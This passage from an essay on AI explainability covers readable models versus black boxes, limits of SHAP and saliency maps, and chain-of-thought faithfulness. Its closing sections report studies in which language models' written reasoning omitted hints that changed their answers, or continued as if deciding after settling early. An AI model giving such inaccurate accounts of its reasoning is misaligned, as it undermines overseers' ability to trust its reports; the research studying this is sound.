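Räz also worries that a simplified account can mislead when there is no good full account for it to simplify. Physicists could check the gas law against a detailed theory of molecules. For a network, the full account is the calculation itself, which nobody can grasp. The bank can still use it to check a simplified explanation by putting an omitted fact back and running the network again, but each run checks the explanation for only one file.

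For a simplification to count as harmless, somebody would have to say what it is for and which cases it covers. They would have to show that, across those cases, restoring what it omits or distorts doesn't change the answer its reader needs, whether the omitted facts are restored singly or in combination. They would also have to test cases near the edge of the range to find out whether the explanation degrades gradually or fails abruptly. Finally, they would have to tell the reader the range in terms she can apply to herself, such as "Tested only on applicants with a credit history" in Marta's case.

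Checking the card-debt explanation doesn't require understanding the whole network. A few runs with the credit history filled in would show that the explanation isn't harmless. But the history takes up several fields, and filling in just one might change very little, so someone at the bank has to suspect that the blank fields matter before trying the right combination. Physicists know what to check because the longer gas equation has a term for every kind of interaction that the simple law ignores, but the bank has no such list for its network.

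## The case for readable models, and the case for tested reliability

The bank needs such a list only because it makes lending decisions with a network that nobody can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that banks, courts and hospitals should use readable models instead of explaining black boxes, which are models too complicated or too secret for people to follow. Some philosophers would rather keep the network and not require explanations, if people have tested the network thoroughly.

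### The argument that explanations must be wrong

If an explanation agreed with the network on every possible loan application, the bank could use the explanation to make its decisions and discard the network. Rudin concludes that if the bank still needs the network, the explanation must disagree with it on some applications. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and people who can't tell which cases are wrong can't trust it in any of them.

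This argument works against a surrogate meant to imitate the whole network. Many explanations are meant to cover much less, and they can be correct but incomplete. "With €3,000 less card debt, the estimate would have been 9%" is true, but no bank could run its lending on it. A surrogate meant only for applicants with full credit histories could match the network on every one of them, and the bank would still need the network for everyone else.

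Which applicants a surrogate gets wrong matters more than how many. Suppose its agreement rate with the network is 90%, so it reaches a different decision for 100 of 1,000 applicants. If all 100 have estimates between 9% and 11%, an auditor can still use the surrogate to see what pushes people far above the limit. But if they are all recent arrivals, the surrogate is worthless to Marta.

So an explanation can be wrong in some cases and still be right in the ones its reader needs. Rudin's practical point still holds, though, because someone has to compare the surrogate with the network to find out where the surrogate fails, and Marta can't. A better surrogate also weakens the case for keeping the network. If a bank's surrogate agrees with its network on 99% of applications, the bank should check whether the surrogate predicts repayment just as well. If it does, the bank can use the surrogate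 instead.

### One dataset, many good models

Rudin's alternative depends on some readable models predicting well. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 loans, and the best model predicts 850 of the outcomes correctly. Many of the 150 misses may come from illnesses, divorces and other events that aren't in the records, so no model could have predicted them. Several different models might get 840 right, one using income and debt, another using job history and savings. Rudin calls the collection of all models that predict nearly as well as the best one a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death.

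A larger and more varied set is more likely to contain a simple model. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, because very different learning methods often score about the same on one dataset. But a large set might still contain no readable model, and a simple model might exist but be very hard to find.

In one well-known case researchers did find one. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, studied 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. They wanted to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. Their program, CORELS, typically produced a list like this, which the reader follows from the top until a line applies:

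- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
- If the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- If the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest sum of its error rate on the training data and a penalty of 0.005 per rule. With about 6,200 people in the training data, an extra rule has to correct roughly 31 predictions to be worth including. The program avoids trying every list by discarding whole families of them once it can prove that none could beat the best list found so far.

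The lists were right 66.5% of the time on people who were not in the training data. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, was right 66.0% of the time. It requires answers to more than 130 questions. If clerks independently get 1% of the answers wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

However, COMPAS is a poor test of whether complexity improves accuracy, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. A better test is to compare simple models with complex learned ones, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Angelino and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy there either.

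The list was still wrong about one person in three, and predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. Like COMPAS, it also wrongly flagged Black people more often than white people. A likely reason is easy to see because the list is short and uses only age, sex and criminal record. The Black people in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes on record, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6 for white people. People can then argue about whether a court should count those facts.

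### When readable models keep up

People disagree about whether a model must lose accuracy to be readable. Many assume it must, and Hamilton Mann argues in Stanford Social Innovation Review that the simplicity that makes a model readable also limits how much information it can use. Rudin calls it a myth that this is *necessarily* so, and notes that a widely known graph of the trade-off, from the American defence research agency DARPA, plotted no data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model, which predicted as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

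Credit records are tabular data, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. One of the strongest readable models for such data is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as a sum of separate contributions. An EBM learns a curve for each column that converts the value into points, then adds up the points. If Marta's bank had used one, an employee could have looked at the curve for credit history and seen how many points a blank entry adds.

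Researchers often compare models by AUC. For a disease, this is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient than to a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM that screened survey answers for heart disease had an AUC of 0.8430. The complex models it was compared with, including boosted trees and neural networks, mostly had AUCs between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while one of the neural networks took more than 19 minutes.

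Readable models also match black boxes on other data, with exceptions. Across 40 datasets in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM averaged 0.9188, slightly ahead of two popular boosted-tree programs, LightGBM at 0.9174 and XGBoost at 0.9168, but its lead was clearest on the 16 datasets that were artificial. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached 0.917 and a readable additive model 0.900, which means the black box would put about 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of people in the right order. Predictors built from explanations of the black box lost little accuracy, so a black box with explanations was a reasonable choice on that paper's data.

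Additive models do worst when the effect of one fact depends on several others. Suppose high debt is dangerous only for people who are both self-employed and new to their trade. An additive model can't represent this because it uses a separate curve for each fact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models stay competitive on tables, particularly small ones, but lose accuracy when such combinations dominate.

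The simplest models lose the most predictive performance. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods on 51 datasets with Elo scores, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten contests in eleven. Linear models, which multiply each column by a weight and add up the results, scored between 856 and 919. A tuned combination of LightGBM models scored 1,532, so it would beat the best linear model about 97% of the time, though Elo scores don't measure the margin.

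Readable models also face stronger competitors than they did when Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models are networks trained in advance on large numbers of tables, many of them artificial, which can then predict from a new table without further training. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the TabArena top ten now consists entirely of these networks and automated systems that combine many models. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own network, rated 1,676, came only 11th of 99. The EBM in the heart study kept up with two earlier networks of this type, but that study covered only one task.

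Whether a readable model is less accurate also depends on what counts as readable. An EBM for Marta's 60 facts would have 60 curves, and often extra charts for pairs of facts. An employee can inspect any one of them, but no applicant could work through them all as easily as a three-rule list. In the 40-dataset comparison, the researchers' own more compact models trailed the leading group by 0.006 to 0.014 AUC. Much of the evidence against a trade-off therefore concerns models that an expert can inspect, and some accuracy is lost when the model has to be short enough for everyone to follow.

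A bank also can't easily tell in advance which readable model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, EBMs and methods that search for a formula usually performed best. For yes-or-no predictions such as default, there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's measurable properties didn't help predict which method would perform best.

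So the bank has to try several, and Rudin would like the law to require this. One proposal would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker one would make companies report how well readable models performed on the same task. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly recommends, as ordinary good practice, starting with a simple model and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance. The weaker proposal seems easier to defend, since it would show regulators the size of the accuracy gap without assuming that there is none.

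None of this carries over easily to images and language. A column such as "card debt" represents a concept people understand, so they can interpret a curve for it. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, because the same pixel may show a cat's ear in one photograph and a curtain in the next. A model that scored each word separately would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike.

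Rudin describes a partial solution for images. A network for identifying birds learns typical parts, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and scores a new photograph by how closely its parts resemble them. Such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A person can see which parts the network matched, and those matches determine the answer. But a deep network still computes the resemblance, and a person can't see why it counted two heads as similar. For language, the sparse models that Gao and colleagues built are a step towards readability, but they need far too much computation to compete with the best systems.

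### Reliability without explanation

Anyone who wants to rely on a large language model or an image classifier therefore needs other grounds for doing so. The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, people are justified in believing what they see in daylight even if they don't know how the retina works. In 2018 Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends it to machine learning, arguing that a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, even if nobody can trace how.

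By "reliable", Durán means that the algorithm has a propensity to be right across a suitable range of cases. A good record isn't enough. A clock that stopped at noon has a perfect record with someone who only ever checks it at noon, but it has no tendency to show the right time. Since nobody can observe a propensity directly, people have to infer it from what Durán calls reliability indicators:

- Technical performance, such as error rates, tests on unfamiliar data, and comparison with the records of real patients.
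- Scientific practice, including whether qualified people built the system and whether its categories fit accepted theory.
- Social scrutiny, in which other people debate, replicate and test the results.

Earlier versions of the theory dealt mainly with technical performance. Durán uses a notorious 2016 experiment to argue that this focus is too narrow. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish people convicted or wanted for crimes from everyone else, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, so the original network had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

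Durán argues that the result still does not justify believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted theory connects it with the distance between someone's eyes. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West later suggested that the network may have been detecting smiles, which seemed more common in the photographs of non-criminals. People could notice this difference by looking at the photographs, without examining how the network worked.

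Durán's favourable example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical knowledge for new uses of drugs. In early 2020 researchers using it proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other doctors warned that it could expose some patients to infections such as shingles, and the researchers agreed that those patients needed caution. Randomised trials later found that the drug reduced deaths among people in hospital. Durán counts this sort of scrutiny as part of what justifies belief in the output. But the trials tested the drug, and their results would have been just as convincing if someone had chosen it at random. They count as one success for the algorithm, which is some reason to take its next suggestion seriously.

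Durán admits that the theory doesn't yet settle how to weigh indicators that conflict. Durán and Pozzi add a problem they call the "tyranny of the few". People rarely have every relevant indicator, so the few they have may count for too much. If the loan officer knows only the network's overall accuracy, she may think it reliable for Marta even though nobody has checked it on recent arrivals.

### The comparison with medicines

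The philosopher Alex John London made a related case for medical AI in 2019. He argued that medicine should judge AI as it judges drugs, by careful tests, in this case of its accuracy, and that insisting on explanations at the expense of accuracy could harm patients. Doctors could establish that aspirin and lithium worked without knowing how. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder.

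A plausible mechanism can also mislead. People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs to suppress those beats. The drugs suppressed the beats, but a large trial found that more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

The comparison with drug trials works less well for loans. Researchers in a trial follow both the patients who got the drug and those who didn't, but a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its network wrongly refuses every recent arrival, the bank's records will contain no recent arrivals who repaid, and the network's accuracy figures may look excellent. To run something like a trial, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people its network would refuse, and accept some losses.

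### New conditions, and reasons owed

Even a properly tested system may fail when conditions change. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest x-rays. John Zech and colleagues found that it was responding to the word "portable" on the images, which identified the type of machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word was a useful clue, but it could stop being useful as soon as a hospital bought different equipment.

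Durán argues that a system may be reliable in one place and unreliable in another, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It reportedly did well in the United States, though Durán notes that many of the claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

A reliabilist can accept this and limit the claim to the conditions covered by the tests, much as regulators want separate evidence before approving an adult medicine for children. But even if we define reliability as a propensity, judging how the x-ray network will do in a new hospital still requires testing it there or knowing what it responds to. Anyone who knew that it responded to "portable" could have predicted the errors. Testing also misses rare failures, even under familiar conditions.

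The other objection is that people may be owed reasons, however accurate the system is. Durán and Pozzi point out that a judge who used a classifier to sentence people by their faces would violate their right to a fair judgment, even if the classifier was nearly always right. A reliabilist can reply that reliability settles only whether to believe an output, not what a court or bank may do with it.

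That reply seems right, but it implies a limit on what testing can achieve. Good tests could justify the loan officer's belief in the 12%, and the bank could still owe Marta an explanation of its decision. The bank might tell her that 12 in 100 people with her estimate failed to repay, which is a reason for the refusal but wouldn't help her discover the blank fields. London's argument is strongest for someone like a patient waiting for a scan result, who needs a correct diagnosis more than reasons. Mann thinks most users of an autocorrect program need it only to be reliable.

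### Explanation as a search

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that people may have to rely on trust even where they would prefer an explanation. The model treats each person's knowledge as a network of linked concepts. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find one the listener already has and build a chain from it to the new one. For example, an engineer explaining a random forest to a doctor might start from gradients and fail, when starting from the idea of second opinions would have worked immediately.

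Truong and colleagues assume nearly ideal conditions. The explainer and the listener are honest and want the explanation to succeed, they communicate perfectly, and the listener accepts any chain, however long. Every concept the explainer has is linked to every other. The only obstacle is that neither knows which concepts they share, so the explainer has to try them one by one.

If the explainer has N concepts, including the one to be explained, and shares K of them with the listener, the expected number of attempts is N/(K + 1). An explainer with 300 concepts needs 30 attempts on average if 9 are shared, and 100 if 2 are shared. An explainer with 3,000 concepts who still shares only 9 needs 300, so greater expertise can make explanation harder.

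Each attempt takes time, and each failure is evidence that the two have less in common than they had hoped. Suppose they initially consider every possible amount of overlap equally likely. The chance of success is then 1/2 on the first attempt, about 1/3 after one failure, and about 1/4 after two. If success is worth €10 to them and an attempt costs €3, the expected gains from these attempts are €5, €3.33 and €2.50. The third is less than the cost, so they should give up after two failures, even though they may well share a concept that would have worked on the third try.

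The listener must then either reject what the explainer says or take it on trust. Truong and colleagues consider trust an inferior substitute, because a person who merely accepts a conclusion can't connect it with other knowledge or adapt it to a new case. They also warn that language models can produce explanations that are convincing but spurious, which may lead people to stop asking for real ones.

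The model shows that honest, willing people can reasonably stop before an explanation succeeds. But its figures depend on a rather unhelpful explainer. In the model, each person can learn the other's concepts only by trying them out, whereas a good teacher begins by asking what the student knows. A few questions could cut 30 attempts to two or three.

When a system cannot be fully explained, Truong and colleagues recommend that developers build verifiable records of reliability in particular fields, which might favour specialised systems over general ones.

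## Whether explanations of single outputs match what the model did

Banks and hospitals still use many networks that nobody has replaced with a readable model, and people usually want an explanation of a single output, such as a loan refusal or a scan result. Most tools for this produce feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A language model can also write an explanation of its own answer. Either kind of explanation can sound sensible but be wrong about what the model did, so researchers have devised ways to check.

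### How attribution methods work

LIME fits its simple equation by giving the most weight to the altered copies closest to the original input, and somebody has to decide what counts as close. Suppose Marta's estimate rises steadily from 9% at €2,000 of card debt to 13% at €6,000, then jumps to 20% at €7,000 and 21% at €8,000. If LIME uses copies within €1,000 of her actual debt of €5,000, the best straight line rises by one percentage point per €1,000. If it uses copies within €3,000 and weights them equally, the line rises by about two points per €1,000. From the second line, Marta would expect paying off €1,000 to lower her estimate by about twice as much as it really would.

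SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for what they add to the winnings. The rule averages each member's credit over every possible joining order. In SHAP the members are features, and a feature joins when its real value replaces a baseline value, usually taken from other people in the training data.

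Suppose the network's estimate for Marta would be 5% if she had €2,000 of debt and a spotless credit history, with her other 58 facts unchanged. Her real debt alone raises it to 7%, her blank credit history alone raises it to 9%, and the two together raise it to 12%. Debt therefore raises the estimate by 2 points if it is added first and 3 if it is added second, an average of 2.5. The blank history raises it by 4 points if added first and 5 if added second, an average of 4.5. The two averages add up to the 7-point rise from 5% to 12%. All 60 facts can be added in more than 10⁸¹ orders, so the software estimates the averages from a sample of orders.

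With this baseline, SHAP correctly attributes most of the difference to the blanks. Now suppose the network and Marta's file stay the same, but the bank's baseline is another recent arrival, who also has a blank history and owes €2,000. The blanks add nothing in either order, so they score 0, and debt gets the full difference of 3 percentage points between 9% and 12%.

For images, a saliency map colours each pixel according to its score. The simplest maps use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes very slightly. The earlier neuron has weights 2 and −3 and outputs 0 whenever its sum is below zero. With inputs of 4 and 1, its gradient is 2 for the first input and −3 for the second. With inputs of 1 and 1, the sum is −1, so small changes have no effect and both gradients are 0, even though raising the first input to 4 would raise the output to 5.

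Several methods are meant to improve on the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real image. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working back through the network, and GradCAM measures gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels.

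### When the scores cancel out

Suppose a model has two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), and outputs 1 only when exactly one is on. Its output is 0 both for (1,1), the case being explained, and for the baseline (0,0). Starting from the baseline, turning on the first input raises the output to 1, and then turning on the second lowers it back to 0. In the other order, the second input adds 1 and the first subtracts 1. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, so each input's value is (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

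A model that always outputs 0 gets exactly the same scores, even though switching off either input changes the first model's output to 1.

SHAP's scores are arithmetically correct here. The two scores must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, which is 0, and the inputs play identical roles, so any method that treats them alike must give each one 0. But an additive explanation assigns a fixed amount to each feature, and in the first model even the direction of an input's effect depends on the other input. So a score of 0 can mean that a feature has no effect, or that it has large effects in opposite directions.

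A bank's network could easily learn something similar. It might treat a new address or a new job alone as a bad sign, but not the two together, because people often move for work. For an applicant with both, an explanation could assign 0 to each, and she could conclude that neither matters. But the network would have rated her lower if the bank had still had her old address on file.

LIME does a little better on the two-input model. If it halves a copy's weight for each input it switches off, its equation gives each input a coefficient of −1/3. A reader would correctly expect the output to rise if either input were switched off, but would expect a rise of 1/3 when the real rise is 1. Some versions of SHAP also score pairs of features, which would reveal the interaction. But Marta's 60 facts form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three, and nobody could read all those scores.

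### A proof about SHAP and similar methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the difficulty extends well beyond toy models. Its main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

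Suppose a network estimates risk from income alone, gives Marta 12%, and gives applicants 10% on average. Completeness requires the feature scores to add up to the difference, so income, the only feature, must score +2 percentage points. It gets this score whether a slightly higher income would raise her estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged. For models with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a feature can be given any score by changing how the model behaves far from a particular input, while keeping its behavior near that input fixed.

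Suppose an auditor sees only the scores and uses some rule, such as answering "yes" whenever the score is positive, to decide whether raising a feature would raise the output. If the rule answers "yes" at least 80% of the time for every model in which the output rises, it will also answer "yes" at least 80% of the time for some models in which the output falls. The auditor could get the same guarantee by ignoring the scores and answering "yes" at random 80% of the time.

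The theorem applies when the type of model is flexible enough to include these awkward cases, as neural networks are, and the baseline includes values away from the input. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show whether the scores mislead people about ordinary networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets: five tables, including one of credit approvals, and three collections of small images. For 20 inputs per network, they used the scores to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They then checked these inferences by altering the feature and rerunning the network.

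SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image test was strict because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people looking at a saliency map usually care about an object or a region.

SHAP divides the difference between an output and a baseline among the input features. It was never meant to predict what happens when a feature changes, but people do use it for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain entry requirements had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. The conclusion may well be right, but a Shapley value near zero isn't enough to establish it.

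### Conflicting scores

Different methods can also give different scores for the same output. For the neuron with weights 2 and −3 and inputs of 1 and 1, both gradients are 0, but the Shapley values against a baseline of 0 and 0 are +1 and −1. Shapley values average each input's effect over both orders in which the inputs can be added. The first input raises the output by 2 if added first and has no effect if added second, while the second input lowers the output by 2 only if added second. Both sets of scores are correct, because gradients measure the effect of very small changes to the present inputs and Shapley values divide up the full change in output from the baseline.

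People who use explanation tools at work often can't resolve conflicts between the tools' explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online study, practitioners relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

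Such conflicts also allow what Sullivan calls explanation hacking, because a bank could pick whichever method gives a suspicious feature the lowest score. Requiring the bank to name its method and baseline before looking at any results would help, but an applicant would still need to know which question the method answers.

### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, erasing what it learned should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they used several methods to draw saliency maps for an image classifier looking at a photograph of a junco, a small bird. They then replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and redrew the maps at each stage until none of the learned weights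 remained.

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data, so a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels, then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct ones. They point out that an explanation can't explain how CT scans relate to diagnoses if it stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random.

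Maps from gradients and GradCAM changed substantially, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. In the first test, their maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network the researchers had destroyed.

With Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline stayed visible long after much of the network had been randomized. But the pattern of positive and negative scores changed much sooner. Its correlation with the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the last layers were randomized, a change that a person looking at the maps would probably have missed.

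Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. Its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A map that outlines the bird persuades people even if the network didn't use the bird, because they would have looked at the bird themselves.

Later researchers have defended some of the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images used. If a photograph contains a single object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The paper instead used images made from several objects, only one of which determined the label. Maps from trained networks concentrated on that object, while maps from random networks also covered the others. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the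 test.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) offers a narrower defence, reporting that methods which leave the gradients unaltered do respond when researchers randomise a network's weights. Guided backpropagation alters the gradients, so this finding doesn't cover it.

The first reply shows that a method that fails the test can still be useful for some purposes. But that doesn't help a doctor who has one map of one scan and can't tell from the picture whether the map reflects anything the network learned. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also points out that passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A map can change completely when the network changes and still be wrong about both networks.

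### Dead salmon and a statistical remedy

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found what looked like brain activity in response. Researchers divide such a scan into thousands of small volumes and test each one for activity. If they run 10,000 tests, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, they should expect about ten false alarms even when there is no brain activity.

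Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even experiments on a network's internal parts can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that sparse autoencoders often scored about as high on standard quality measures with untrained language models as with trained ones.

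Méloux and colleagues demonstrate the problem using film reviews and BERT, an older language model from Google. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the activity in each of BERT's layers whether a review was favourable. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, which researchers would often take as evidence that BERT had learned to represent opinions.

They then trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. None of the trained model's layers did significantly better than these copies. The copies hadn't learned what a good review is, but their random calculations scramble a word like "terrible" without erasing it, so a probe can learn to recognise the scrambled version.

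The proposed remedy is to compare an explanation with what the same method finds in randomised networks, as well as with guessing. A researcher chooses a measure of how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the real network. The researcher then applies the method to randomised copies of the network, counts how many score at least as well, adds 1, and divides by the number of copies plus 1. If none of 20 copies scores as well, the result is 1/21, or about 4.8%, just under the 5% threshold that scientists often use. If one copy does, the result rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%, and the explanation fails the test.

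The same test can also support a claim. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia, a small language model. The embeddings, the numbers the model first uses to represent each word, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The figure fell to about 38% after random layers processed them. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the model. So the trained layers had learned something about geography, though much less than the probe's raw score suggests.

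Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report how much an explanation varies when they repeat the analysis on other data. When several explanations fit equally well, as can also happen with accounts of a network's circuits, researchers should report all of them. These checks need not take much computation, because researchers can scramble part of an existing network without retraining it and reuse most of the activity they have already recorded.

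Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the field's improvements so far have been statistical, such as limiting how complex a probe may be. This is their reply to the objection that the field needs better methods and not more statistics. They admit that their approach doesn't stop researchers from choosing a question that favours the explanation they prefer, and ask only that researchers make the choice public. They also exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

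Even a well-run comparison with random networks can't fully establish that an explanation is reliable. SHAP scores for the bank's network would probably differ greatly from those for a scrambled copy, because the real network has learned about lending. But the real network's scores could still mislead Marta about whether paying off her card would help.

### Where attributions are useful

Attributions are most dependable when a model is close to a sum of separate effects. All the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. They suspect that gradients and LIME did fairly well on tabular data because networks trained on it can be quite simple. Gradients are reliable even in a complicated model if the changes to the input are small enough, but those changes may be much smaller than the ones an applicant has in mind.

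A user with a specific question can often rerun the model instead of using the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to detect whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, assuming that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five runs at randomly chosen values give a 92% chance of detecting this with one feature. Ten features that can all vary together take roughly 20,000 runs. A bank's computer could probably do that in seconds for one applicant, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could search all 60 facts this way.

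Attributions can help people choose what to test. When LIME picked out the snow in the wolf photographs, it gave people a hypothesis they could test by painting out the snow and rerunning the network. In Marta's case, a SHAP score of 4.5 for the blank history would be a good reason to fill in the fields and rerun the model, which gives a new estimate of 7%. The rerun is much better evidence than the score, but without the score the bank might never have tried it. Attributions can still be useful for this purpose if they produce a fair number of false leads, but not if they give a score of 0 to the one fact that matters, as would happen to Marta if the baseline had the same blank fields.

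### What language models write about themselves

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this text like any other, by predicting one token after another, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text describes the calculation behind the answer. A chain of thought still seems a much better explanation than a list of scores, because it sets out a whole argument in ordinary language.

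Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation has high behavioural faithfulness because the method it describes always gives the right sum. But it has little explanatory faithfulness because the model used a different method, just as Anna did when her additions were explained with Ben's formula.

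In that case the model explained itself after answering. Reasoning written before the answer can be part of the calculation, because the model reads its own text as it goes on, and researchers can test whether it is. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which one team cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes and reworded it. For example, a model might write "7 × 8 = 56" before adding 5, and a researcher could change 56 to 54 and let the model continue. If it answers 59, it is using the written step, and if it answers 61, it probably got the result some other way. The team's results depended on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single figure describes how faithful a model's reasoning is.

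These edits can show that a model uses what it wrote, but they can't reveal an influence it left out. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer. If a model chose the hinted answer only when it saw the hint, the hint had very probably changed its answer. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned relying on the hint.

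When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time, averaged over the kinds of hint. In the remaining cases, the reasoning gave some other argument for an answer that the model would probably not have given without the hint.

Later work suggests that a model's reasoning text can mention influences that its final answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword analysis of reasoning models that anyone can download, in which 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged a hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. If that pattern is common, a customer who sees only the answer gets a worse explanation than a developer who can read the reasoning. The paper also cites a study of models' internal activity, which found that some models settled on an answer early but kept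 writing reasoning as if they were still deciding.

*Lie to Me* describes a study that found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study used only one kind of hint, a suggestion from the user, on one set of questions.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to judging faithfulness, as such studies do, by whether the reasoning mentions the hint. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on it.

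This is a good reason not to read 25% as the share of explanations that are true. A hint might lead a model to look harder at one option, find a sound argument for it, and write that argument down. The argument could then be part of how the model reached its answer. But the hint studies count only cases where the answer changed when the hint appeared, so someone who asks why the model answered C instead of B needs to know about the hint, just as Marta needed to know about the blank fields more than about her card debt.

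### Reasoning that models don't write down

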